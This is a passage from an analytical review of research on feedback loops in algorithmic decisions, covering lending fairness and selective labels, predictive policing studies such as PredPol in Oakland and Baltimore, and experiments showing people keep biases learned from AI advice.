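A stable model may also be a poor one for the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when a fairer policy becomes the cheaper one once borrowers have changed. A loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point of 80% brings no expected profit today. Suppose that repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 88%. That next loan has an expected profit of 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 4, or 0.40. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application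 and loses nothing more. Lending now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.32, in expected later profit, whereas an applicant refused now still offers no expected profit the next time.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that where such a gain exists for the disadvantaged group, a policy that gives fairness little or no weight is never the best choice after deployment. Some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. The proof covers rules that never reduce lending to any group. If a rule also narrows the gap by refusing more applicants from the advantaged group, the result holds only if the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one.

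They also ran simulations on American credit scores for White and Black consumers, in which a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, every cutoff for Black applicants between the lender's preferred 655 and about 620 was worse than some lower one. When repayment added 150 points, the same was true of every cutoff from 655 down to about 550. Under a rule that equalised refusal rates, however, the lender lost so much by refusing White applicants that ignoring fairness remained the cheapest policy.

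The comparison counts only the lender's results after scores have changed, so it omits any losses on the original loans. Those losses are negligible near the break-even point but could be large at a cutoff of 550. Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender can appear to improve by harming its borrowers. In a simulation where repayment never raised a score, riskier lending caused defaults, and a larger share of the people the lender then refused were bad risks. The lender's accuracy therefore improved, but its profit did not.

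### Errors that retraining cannot find

A lender that underestimates how often a group of applicants repays can repeat the mistake indefinitely, even if it retrains its model, because it gets no repayment data on people it refuses. Suppose it believes that applicants with no credit history repay 60% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. It breaks even at 80%, so it refuses them all. Next year's data contain no such borrowers, and the retrained model repeats the error. If the lender had believed 85% when the true figure was 60%, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults and soon corrected its estimate.

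This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. The lender could make 100 trial loans to find out, but it has little reason to because it expects the trial to lose 100. The trial would actually earn 25. Competition offers some protection, because a rival without the mistaken belief could profit from these applicants. It offers much less if every lender buys the same model or trains its own on the same records.

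Selective labels also undermine checks for fairness. Equality of opportunity requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. An auditor who has repayment records only for accepted applicants will calculate that share as 100% in every group, so the lender always passes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. As a remedy, they train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, giving extra weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble those refused. Their method also encourages the lender to accept some uncertain applicants, because the predictions would otherwise be based on little relevant data.

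They tested the method on a simulated lender over 10,000 rounds. Among people who would repay, methods that used data only from accepted applicants left a gap of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, slightly better than a rival method that had access to every applicant's true outcome. The lender began with 1,000 units of money, and its average reward was lower under the new method, at about 1,246 compared with about 1,625 under the methods that left the large gap.

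The guarantee requires that every kind of applicant the lender might refuse has had some chance of acceptance in the past. Real lenders with fixed cutoffs break this condition. When Valdrighi and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem, in which the lender always refused the least promising applicants, the gap was still only 5 points. But in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise students' chances of passing an exam, no method brought the gap below 12 points.

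### What happens over many rounds

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups over generations of college admissions. Each person has either high or low earning potential. The college admits people with high potential first and treats the groups alike. Those it admits have high potential in the next generation with probability *p*, while most others have low potential.

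If the college has places for 30% of the population and *p* is 0.9, the groups slowly return to parity on average, with 27% of each having high potential. Close to parity, the equations imply that about 86% of a gap carries over to the next generation, so the gap takes between four and five generations to halve. If *p* is 0.5, only 41% carries over. A more effective college therefore makes an existing gap last longer, because its graduates' advantage passes more reliably to the next generation. Chance also keeps opening new gaps, which can be large when the groups are small, as among colleagues competing for promotion.

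Pokharel and colleagues then assume that members of whichever group is ahead have a slightly better chance of high potential even if they miss college, perhaps because they know more successful people. With an extra chance of only 3 percentage points, the groups settle at about 35% and 20% and stay there. At 15 points, the leading group takes every college place. A smaller advantage is enough for complete exclusion when places are scarcer, and 2.5 points is enough when there is room for only 10% of the population. As in the Pólya urn, which group ends up ahead depends on luck. A more detailed simulation, with a continuous scale of ability, showed the same pattern. However, the gap is permanent only if nobody intervenes, since neither version gives the losing group any way to change the admission rule.

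*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about lending. In a single round, a lender may have to give up nearly all its profit to equalise two groups' average scores, even when the groups start out almost the same. Over many rounds, it can narrow the gap at little cost if it keeps lending to people whose scores are likely to rise, including some on whom it expects to lose money at first. In the earlier group of 100 applicants, those initially unprofitable borrowers would be the thirty with a 75% chance of repaying. As their scores rise, lending to them becomes profitable, and the profits from later loans cover the early losses.

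The assumptions behind this result are strong. In one version, borrowers of this kind must hardly ever fail to repay. On a scale from 0 to 100, with a five-point advantage for the better-off group, the permitted failure rate could easily be below 1%. Serious arrears were far more common among the borrowers with middling scores whom Bakker and colleagues studied. In another version, the lender observes several loans to each person before it adjusts the score, and every score must rise on average. The lender must also be patient, and it never lends to people whose scores it expects to fall, so any part of the gap that comes from them remains. Jabbari and Wang's simulation is somewhat reassuring, although its million borrowers were synthetic. The gap shrank and profits exceeded those of three other policies, even though repayment rates violated one of the assumptions.

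### The numbers that decide the outcome

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a policy's effect. The table shows the change in the average score of the same 100 applicants under three sets of assumptions. Repayment adds 75 points in all three.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Default −150, refusal 0 | Default −75, refusal 0 | Default −150, refusal −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the bank's own choice) | +5.3 | +6.0 | −39.8 |
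| 40% | +10.9 | +17.3 | −19.1 |
| 69% | 0 | +17.3 | −15.5 |
| 80% | −4.1 | +17.3 | −14.1 |

Lending to 80% of the group is the worst of the four policies in the first column. If the loss from a default is halved, this policy ties for the best. If a refusal counts as a 50-point loss, lending to 80% does the least harm and the bank's own choice does the most. Liu and colleagues argue for counting a refusal as zero because a declined application barely affects a credit score compared with a default. That is reasonable for the score itself, but the other losses from a refused loan, such as an unfinished degree, could be much larger.

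Over longer periods, a gap between groups is more likely to close if lenders sometimes accept uncertain applicants, if people respond to better chances by training, and if success in one generation doesn't give the whole group a head start in the next. The gap is more likely to last if places are scarce and each success strongly predicts another.

Few of these numbers come from field data. The American credit data in these simulations show how scores differ between groups and how often people with each score repay, but not how much a loan changes a borrower's later score. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore assume those changes and try several values. Pokharel and colleagues likewise choose the size of the group advantage. The bank study by Delis and colleagues estimates how refusal affects income, but not how it affects applicants' chances of repaying. A lender could measure the missing effects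 by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, then tracking for some years both the applicants it accepted and those it refused. The trial would also reveal mistaken refusals, which don't show up in the lender's ordinary data.

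## Simulations and field trials of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers should patrol. PredPol, which The Markup (2021) describes as one of the first such programs and reportedly the most widely used, came out in 2011. It divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side. For each square, it adds a constant background rate of crime to a temporary increase for each recent crime. That increase fades over time, as aftershocks do after an earthquake. Officers receive a map of the squares with the highest totals and patrol them when they have time.

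Critics fear that predictive policing creates a feedback loop. Officers sent to an area find offences there that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The new records raise the area's predicted crime rate, so officers are sent back. This loop could preserve the effects of prejudiced policing long after the prejudice had gone. Researchers have studied it with equations, simulations and field data, and their results seem at first to conflict.

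### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. In 2010, two mostly poor and non-White areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland.

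Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although both groups used drugs at similar rates. This result did not require a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records. To study a loop, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the additions back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere.

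The 20% figure is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols uncovered extra crime. PredPol also said that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make predictions. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that residents' reports are uneven too, so any police data will be biased. Her reply is good on bias but weaker on the feedback loop, because residents can report a burglary whether or not police are patrolling nearby.

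### One officer and two neighbourhoods

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out when the feedback loop runs away. Their model is a version of the Pólya urn in which each ball represents a recorded crime. Each day, one officer visits neighbourhood A or B, with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's share of the records. The officer adds any crime they find to the records. The first version of the model leaves out crimes reported by residents.

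Let *x* be A's share of the records, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a visit to A or B uncovers a crime. On an average day, the officer adds *x* × *a* crimes to A's record and (1 − *x*) × *b* to B's. A's share of the new records is therefore

*x* × *a* / (*x* × *a* + (1 − *x*) × *b*)

If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, this equals *x*, so on average the new records repeat the old split, whatever it was. If police once patrolled A more heavily out of prejudice, no one could detect the mistake from the later data.

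If *b* is even slightly higher than *a*, A's share of the new records is always below *x*, and *x* drifts towards zero. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go to B 52% of the time.

The proof describes the very long run, which can take an extremely long time to reach. If chance is ignored, B's records grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power *b*/*a*, which is 1.1 here. Starting from 100 records each, B would have twice as many as A only after the police had recorded about 300,000 crimes. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most drug crime, which had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing daily.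 Over 1,000 days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime, although patrols allocated in proportion to incidents would have gone there 56.7% of the time.

Reports from residents change the result a great deal. Suppose residents report crimes at the rates *a* and *b* wherever the officer goes, and the software gives these reports the same weight as the officer's own discoveries. A's share then settles where

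*x* = (*x* × *a* + *a*) / (*x* × *a* + (1 − *x*) × *b* + *a* + *b*)

With rates of 10% and 11%, A ends up with 46.4% of patrols instead of its proportional 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the busier neighbourhood gets 59.9% instead of 56.7%. The distortion is now modest and stable, and the starting records no longer affect its final size. However, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when Ensign and colleagues ran it on both kinds of record.

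Their correction discards some of the incidents that police found only because they were present. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department keeps 10% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. When A's share of patrols is *x*, A contributes *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*) to the records and B contributes (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*, so the ratio of new records from A to those from B is *a* to *b*, whatever *x* is. The department keeps all the residents' reports, and gives full weight to those from the neighbourhood the officer didn't visit. In simulations with this correction, patrols settled near the correct shares.

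A police department could do this without access to the software's inner workings. But the correction assumes that officers discover crime and residents report it in proportion to how much occurs. If officers search people more aggressively in A, or if people in B rarely call the police, the corrected records will still be wrong.

### Crimes that nobody reports

Residents' willingness to report crime varies a lot. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% in the district of Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme. They used the survey figures to simulate six years of crime, trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it pick the 50 square kilometres with the most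 predicted crime each day. The simulation had no feedback loop, because patrols didn't affect crime or the records.

The predictions were still badly skewed. Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city, but the model found only about a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it found 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because the survey couldn't show how reporting varied within a district.

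This is a continuing harm, which would fade if people everywhere became equally willing to report crime. It can also mean too little policing, and it doesn't always follow race or poverty in the expected direction. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing.

People make the same mistake without software. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft), 182 Colombian police captains guessed which of two invented neighbourhoods had more crime, given the number of reports and the reporting rate for each. For example, 120 reports at a rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime,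 and 41% of the time when it didn't.

In one version of the task, reporting rates were unequal from the start, and choosing a place raised its reporting rate in the next round. In this version, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overprediction. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates didn't help on average, because the captains who most needed the correction overrode it. The task was artificial, but captains usually assign patrols in Colombia. A department that gives up its software may therefore still get the same feedback loop from its officers' own decisions.

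### Prediction compared with ordinary hot spots policing

Hot spots policing is the older practice of mapping past crimes and sending officers to the places where those crimes cluster. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PredPol in a simulation of Baltimore. The simulation started from the city's real crime records and covered 300 days from January 2019. The study tested two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of records and the other using all records since the start of 2018.

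Each day, the method being tested assigned officers to neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. The detected crimes then became part of the next day's records. Semsar and colleagues ran every method 20 times in each of eight settings. Each setting had either 40 or 400 officers, included all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and used records with or without residents' reports, which covered 40% of crimes.

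On average over the 300 days, PredPol did best on most measures. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods on two measures: average police presence, in five settings, and police presence relative to crime, in six. But its advantage tended to shrink, and by the last day hot spots policing with the longer records was the most accurate method in six settings. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew.

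| Inequality that grew over the 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, longer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in average police share, which usually changed fastest under hot spots policing with one month of records. A city that tested these methods for a year could reasonably choose PredPol and regret it later, though the simulation ended too early to show whether inequality under PredPol would ever exceed inequality under the other methods.

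The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. With all crimes, the places it most often over-policed relative to their crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Some racial gaps appeared to close only because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and these gaps might later have reversed.

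Semsar and colleagues assume that recorded crime is all the crime that occurred, so they treat any bias in Baltimore's records as fact. They also assume that residents everywhere are equally likely to report crime and that patrols never deter it. Their detection rule favours methods that spread officers out, because a second officer in the same place adds only half as much as the first. This probably explains part of the link they found between accuracy and an even spread of police.

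### Evidence from real patrols

The main randomised evidence comes from Los Angeles, where three police divisions tested the algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares, chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst. Which one was used each day was random, and the officers didn't know which it was. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of map in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people arrested. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days.

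Arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the squares. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm better identifying places with more crime, since arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The researchers had ties to PredPol, but their design was sound for testing whether the algorithm's maps changed who got arrested compared with the analysts' maps. If both kinds of map sent officers to the same over-policed groups, the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether the arrests were biased in the first place.

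The trial could not have detected the long-run loop either. Each division kept switching between the two maps, so anything officers found on an algorithm day entered records that the analysts could also use the next day. Any loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, crimes mostly reported by victims, and no division took part for more than eight months. To test the loop, a city would have to assign whole districts to one method for years, base each district's predictions on its own records, and track where patrols went.

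*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the loop's central link, the effect of a patrol on recorded crime. In November 2019, a large, unnamed American jurisdiction added burglaries to the crime data that PredPol used. The software kept calculating squares the old way in the background, but officers no longer saw those results. This let Jabri compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares they weren't told to patrol. Showing squares to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares, with no sign that the crime had moved nearby. There was weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents.

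Whether the loop shrinks or widens the gap therefore depends on the kind of crime. Patrols that deter burglary reduce the records that brought them there, which shrinks the gap. Patrols that produce traffic stops would widen it if the software used traffic offences. Jabri also found that putting a square on the map widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because arrests of White people fell. The gap in traffic arrests widened similarly, but seemingly because arrests of Black people rose. Jabri compared mapped squares with unmapped ones, while the Los Angeles trial compared two kinds of map, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

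A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions, and many may not have done so. The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 American police forces from 2018 to 2021. The most heavily targeted areas tended to have a larger share of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in a predicted area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. The Markup concluded that the targeting at best reproduced how officers already worked.

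The field evidence suggests a runaway loop was unlikely with PredPol as most departments used it. The software relied mainly on data about crimes that victims report and patrols can deter, and officers often seem to have given it little attention. The risk is greater where software uses drug offences, traffic stops or arrests, because police largely create those records themselves.

### Who dropped the software, and what remained

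Police in Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing budget costs. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had found it unclear whether the software affected crime, according to a 2023 WIRED article reposted in TGN's Newsletter. Jaspreet Momi lists other cancelled contracts for predictive or data-analysis software in Santa Cruz, New Orleans, New Jersey and Arizona. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that they rarely matched reported crimes. In the last week of January 2021, PredPol was still producing predictions for 18 of the 38 forces in The Markup's earlier analysis. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023.

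These contracts seem to have ended at least as much because of cost and poor results as because of any finding of discrimination. Those pressures can correct some failures, but they would not remove a system that was effective and unfair. Outsiders had little chance to check for unfairness. The Markup filed more than 100 requests for police records, and most agencies refused. Reporters obtained the predictions only because the company had left them on an unsecured server.

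The general approach has outlasted the company. The R Street Institute still considers predictive policing promising if departments verify that it works and add safeguards (*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, 2026). Many police agencies around San Francisco are buying data-analysis software from Peregrine (Firstenberg, *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*, 2026), though this kind of software doesn't necessarily predict where to patrol. According to a 404 Media investigation summarised on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, the US Border Patrol's predictive units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass intelligence to local police, who then stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. Police learn only what is in the cars they stop, which is the same problem of selective labels that lenders face.

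It is harder to establish whether racial disparities outlived the software, because none of these studies follows a city from before it adopted a system until after it dropped it. Disparities are common, however. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents, or roughly 18% more where the Black share was 50 points higher. The disparity remained after the researchers accounted for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for police. They don't separate cities that used predictive software from those that didn't, so their figures can't show how much it contributed. But PredPol's targeting closely followed existing arrest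 patterns, so dropping it probably left in place most of the disparity, which had other causes.

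## Experiments on whether people keep the biases they learn from AI

If people absorb a system's errors and keep repeating them unaided, the bias remains after the system is gone. A city that drops its policing software, for example, still has the officers who used it. Psychologists can test for this by giving people a biased system, taking it away and observing what they do next. Existing tests support the idea that people keep the bias, but nearly all of these tests ended within minutes.

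### Errors that remain when the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI. These were correct for 50 of the 60 pictures and always wrong for the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. The task was easy, and people without the AI misclassified only about 6% of those ten pictures.

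In one experiment with 199 people, participants who received AI advice misclassified 35% of the ten pictures. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. Those who had used it still misclassified 18% of the pictures with a 40/60 split, compared with 5% for those who had not. They also tended to follow the AI's bias on evenly split pictures, although it had never advised them on that kind. In a later experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was removed, even though about four-fifths of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

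The same psychologists repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the largest of three new experiments, with 243 people, one group used the AI, another used it after reading a warning that such systems can be biased, and a third never used the AI. The table shows how many more errors AI users made than non-users on the pictures the AI got wrong.

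| Experiment | Extra errors with the AI | Extra errors after its removal | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 29 points | 13 points | 45% |
| 2023, 197 people | 30 points | 26 points | 87% |
| 2026, no warning | 31 points | 18 points | 58% |
| 2026, with a warning | 28 points | 9 points | 32% |

The evidence that people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it is stronger than the evidence that a warning prevents this. Once the AI was removed, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

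The last column roughly measures *r* over a few minutes. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that AI can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their unaided phase came directly after the assisted one, and the 2026 sessions took only about 13 or 14 minutes. If 45% of an effect remains after a few minutes, that remainder might disappear within an hour or last for months. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again, in which case the errors should soon fade. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, in which case the errors could last longer. Participants' answers on the evenly split pictures fit the second explanation better, because looking carefully could not settle those.

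The participants were students and online volunteers, but professionals may also keep biases they learn from AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic bias in later unaided decisions. The trainees also did slightly better on the kinds of cases the AI had judged correctly, so they seem to have learned from both its correct judgments and its mistakes.

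### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied what happens when an AI trained on people's judgements influences other people. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces, each set shown for half a second, were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that response 65% of the time.

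Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's. They had shown no overall bias beforehand. With the network, they answered "more sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% in the last block of trials. The original bias of 3 percentage points had therefore doubled on average after passing from people to the network and back, and had nearly quadrupled by the last block.

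The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53% of them were "more sad", the pictures would not help to predict them, so the most accurate strategy would be to answer "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, and it did that. When the answers were accurate apart from the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. Amplification is therefore a greater risk where human judgements are inconsistent, as they probably are in hiring.

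When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow. People were more easily swayed by a partner they believed to be an AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% with a person. When the researchers presented a person's answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements.

Accurate systems improved people's judgements. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 percentage points too high raised their estimates by about 5 points over five blocks of trials, while an accurate one cut their average error by 3.6 points. People recognised the accurate algorithm's influence more readily than the biased one's, although the two were equally strong.

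Only one of the main experiments measured judgements after exposure to the AI had ended. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards they chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot do not determine how long these effects last. They also never trained a new network on the second group's answers, so the bias passed from people to AI and back only once.

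### Hiring recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied an allocation decision in which 528 people read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The AI recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the "moderate" level of bias on how three real language models ranked résumés.

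| AI recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25% |
| Always favoured the others | 9% |

In some conditions, the advice swayed even participants who rated it as poor. This makes human review less effective at correcting AI, and Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

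The experiment can't show whether the bias persists, because the round without AI always came first. But the rounds with neutral and biased recommendations came in random order, and the data are public, so someone could check whether people who had just seen biased advice chose differently in the neutral round than people who hadn't. The neutral advice would itself pull their choices back towards an even split, though.

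People followed the recommendations whichever way these were biased. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar result for gender stereotypes, which all four groups held at the start and which then changed with the bias of a simulated AI. If people are this easily led, a fair replacement might undo much of the harm a biased system has done to their judgement. People are more likely to keep the bias if an organisation withdraws the system and puts nothing better in its place.

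### A model of shared false belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled what could happen if people and AI kept influencing each other. In their model, an AI and its users try to estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, imprecise measurement in every round. The AI combines its measurements with the users' beliefs, and the users combine their own measurements with the AI's answer. The users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the AI, and the double counting repeats in the next round.

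Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The outcome depends on the product

*n* × *a* × *b*

If the product of the number of users and the two weights is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, old confidence multiplies with each round trip and overwhelms new measurements, so early errors determine the final belief. With 100 users and weights of 0.2, the product is 4, so each round trip counts the old evidence four times. With the same number of users, weights just above 0.1 would be enough for lock-in.

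That threshold sounds easy to pass only because this AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, *a* would be 1/*n* and the product would be *b*, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member's view less weight as a group grows. The proof also counts a final belief as false if it is even slightly wrong.

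The model's lock-in also depends on people continuing to use the AI. Each user keeps a private estimate based only on their own measurements. If people stop listening to the AI, *b* drops to zero and, in the model, their beliefs immediately return to that estimate. The false belief therefore lasts only while people listen to the AI, which falls far short of the indefinite lock-in of a society's values. Vicente and Matute's participants could not set the AI's advice aside so completely, which suggests that the model is too optimistic on this point.

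Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four topics taken from Reddit. In each round, the copies consulted another copy that posed as an expert but took its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than people would.

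### What the ChatGPT conversations show

The only evidence from ordinary use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They scored the diversity of users' messages by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean two concepts typically share a cluster of about a thousand. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

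If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend should also turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, it did at all three replacements with usable data, though the results on other measures were unclear for one of them. Qiu and colleagues also compared the messages each of the most active 1% of users wrote before and after the replacements. Diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

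They call this partial support because the results are mixed and they don't know why diversity dropped. The main strength of their method is that a gradual change in who used the site would not produce a sudden bend in the trend. But there are only three dates, and any other change on those dates would look the same. A new version may differ from the old one in style, ability or willingness to discuss certain subjects, and any of these could change what people type. Users may also have moved some tasks from one model to the other, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap.

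Even a real fall in diversity would be weak evidence of lock-in. People's requests to a chatbot are a poor guide to their beliefs, and people can converge on true ideas as well as false ones. The study also didn't follow people who stopped using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether their range of ideas recovered.

### From minutes to decades

The longest follow-up in this research was two months, in a study by Corbett and Tangen that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. An AI talked people out of common misconceptions about psychology, and two months later they still held fewer misconceptions than people who had had a neutral conversation with an AI. An AI's influence can therefore last for months, but true beliefs probably last more easily than false ones, because later experience tends to confirm them. Biases are most likely to last where selective labels hide people's mistakes, as in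 hiring.

A bias held only by individuals also disappears from an organisation as they leave. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only 11% of those who used a biased system will remain after ten years. To last for decades, the bias must reach people who never used the system. Experienced staff could teach it to newcomers, managers could write it into hiring criteria, or engineers could train the next model on biased decisions. Applicants might also respond to lower expectations by training less, as in Coate and Loury's model. The experiments provide evidence that people can learn a bias from a system, and Glickman and Sharot also provide evidence that a new model can learn it from people's judgements. None of the experiments tests whether a bias can survive a complete change of staff.

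*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes a trial design that could partly measure whether people keep the biases they learn from AI. Some decision-makers always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it on different dates. Comparing those who lost it with those who never had it shows how much of its influence remains, and the staggered dates would help show whether that influence fades. Such designs are unusual. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated exposure.

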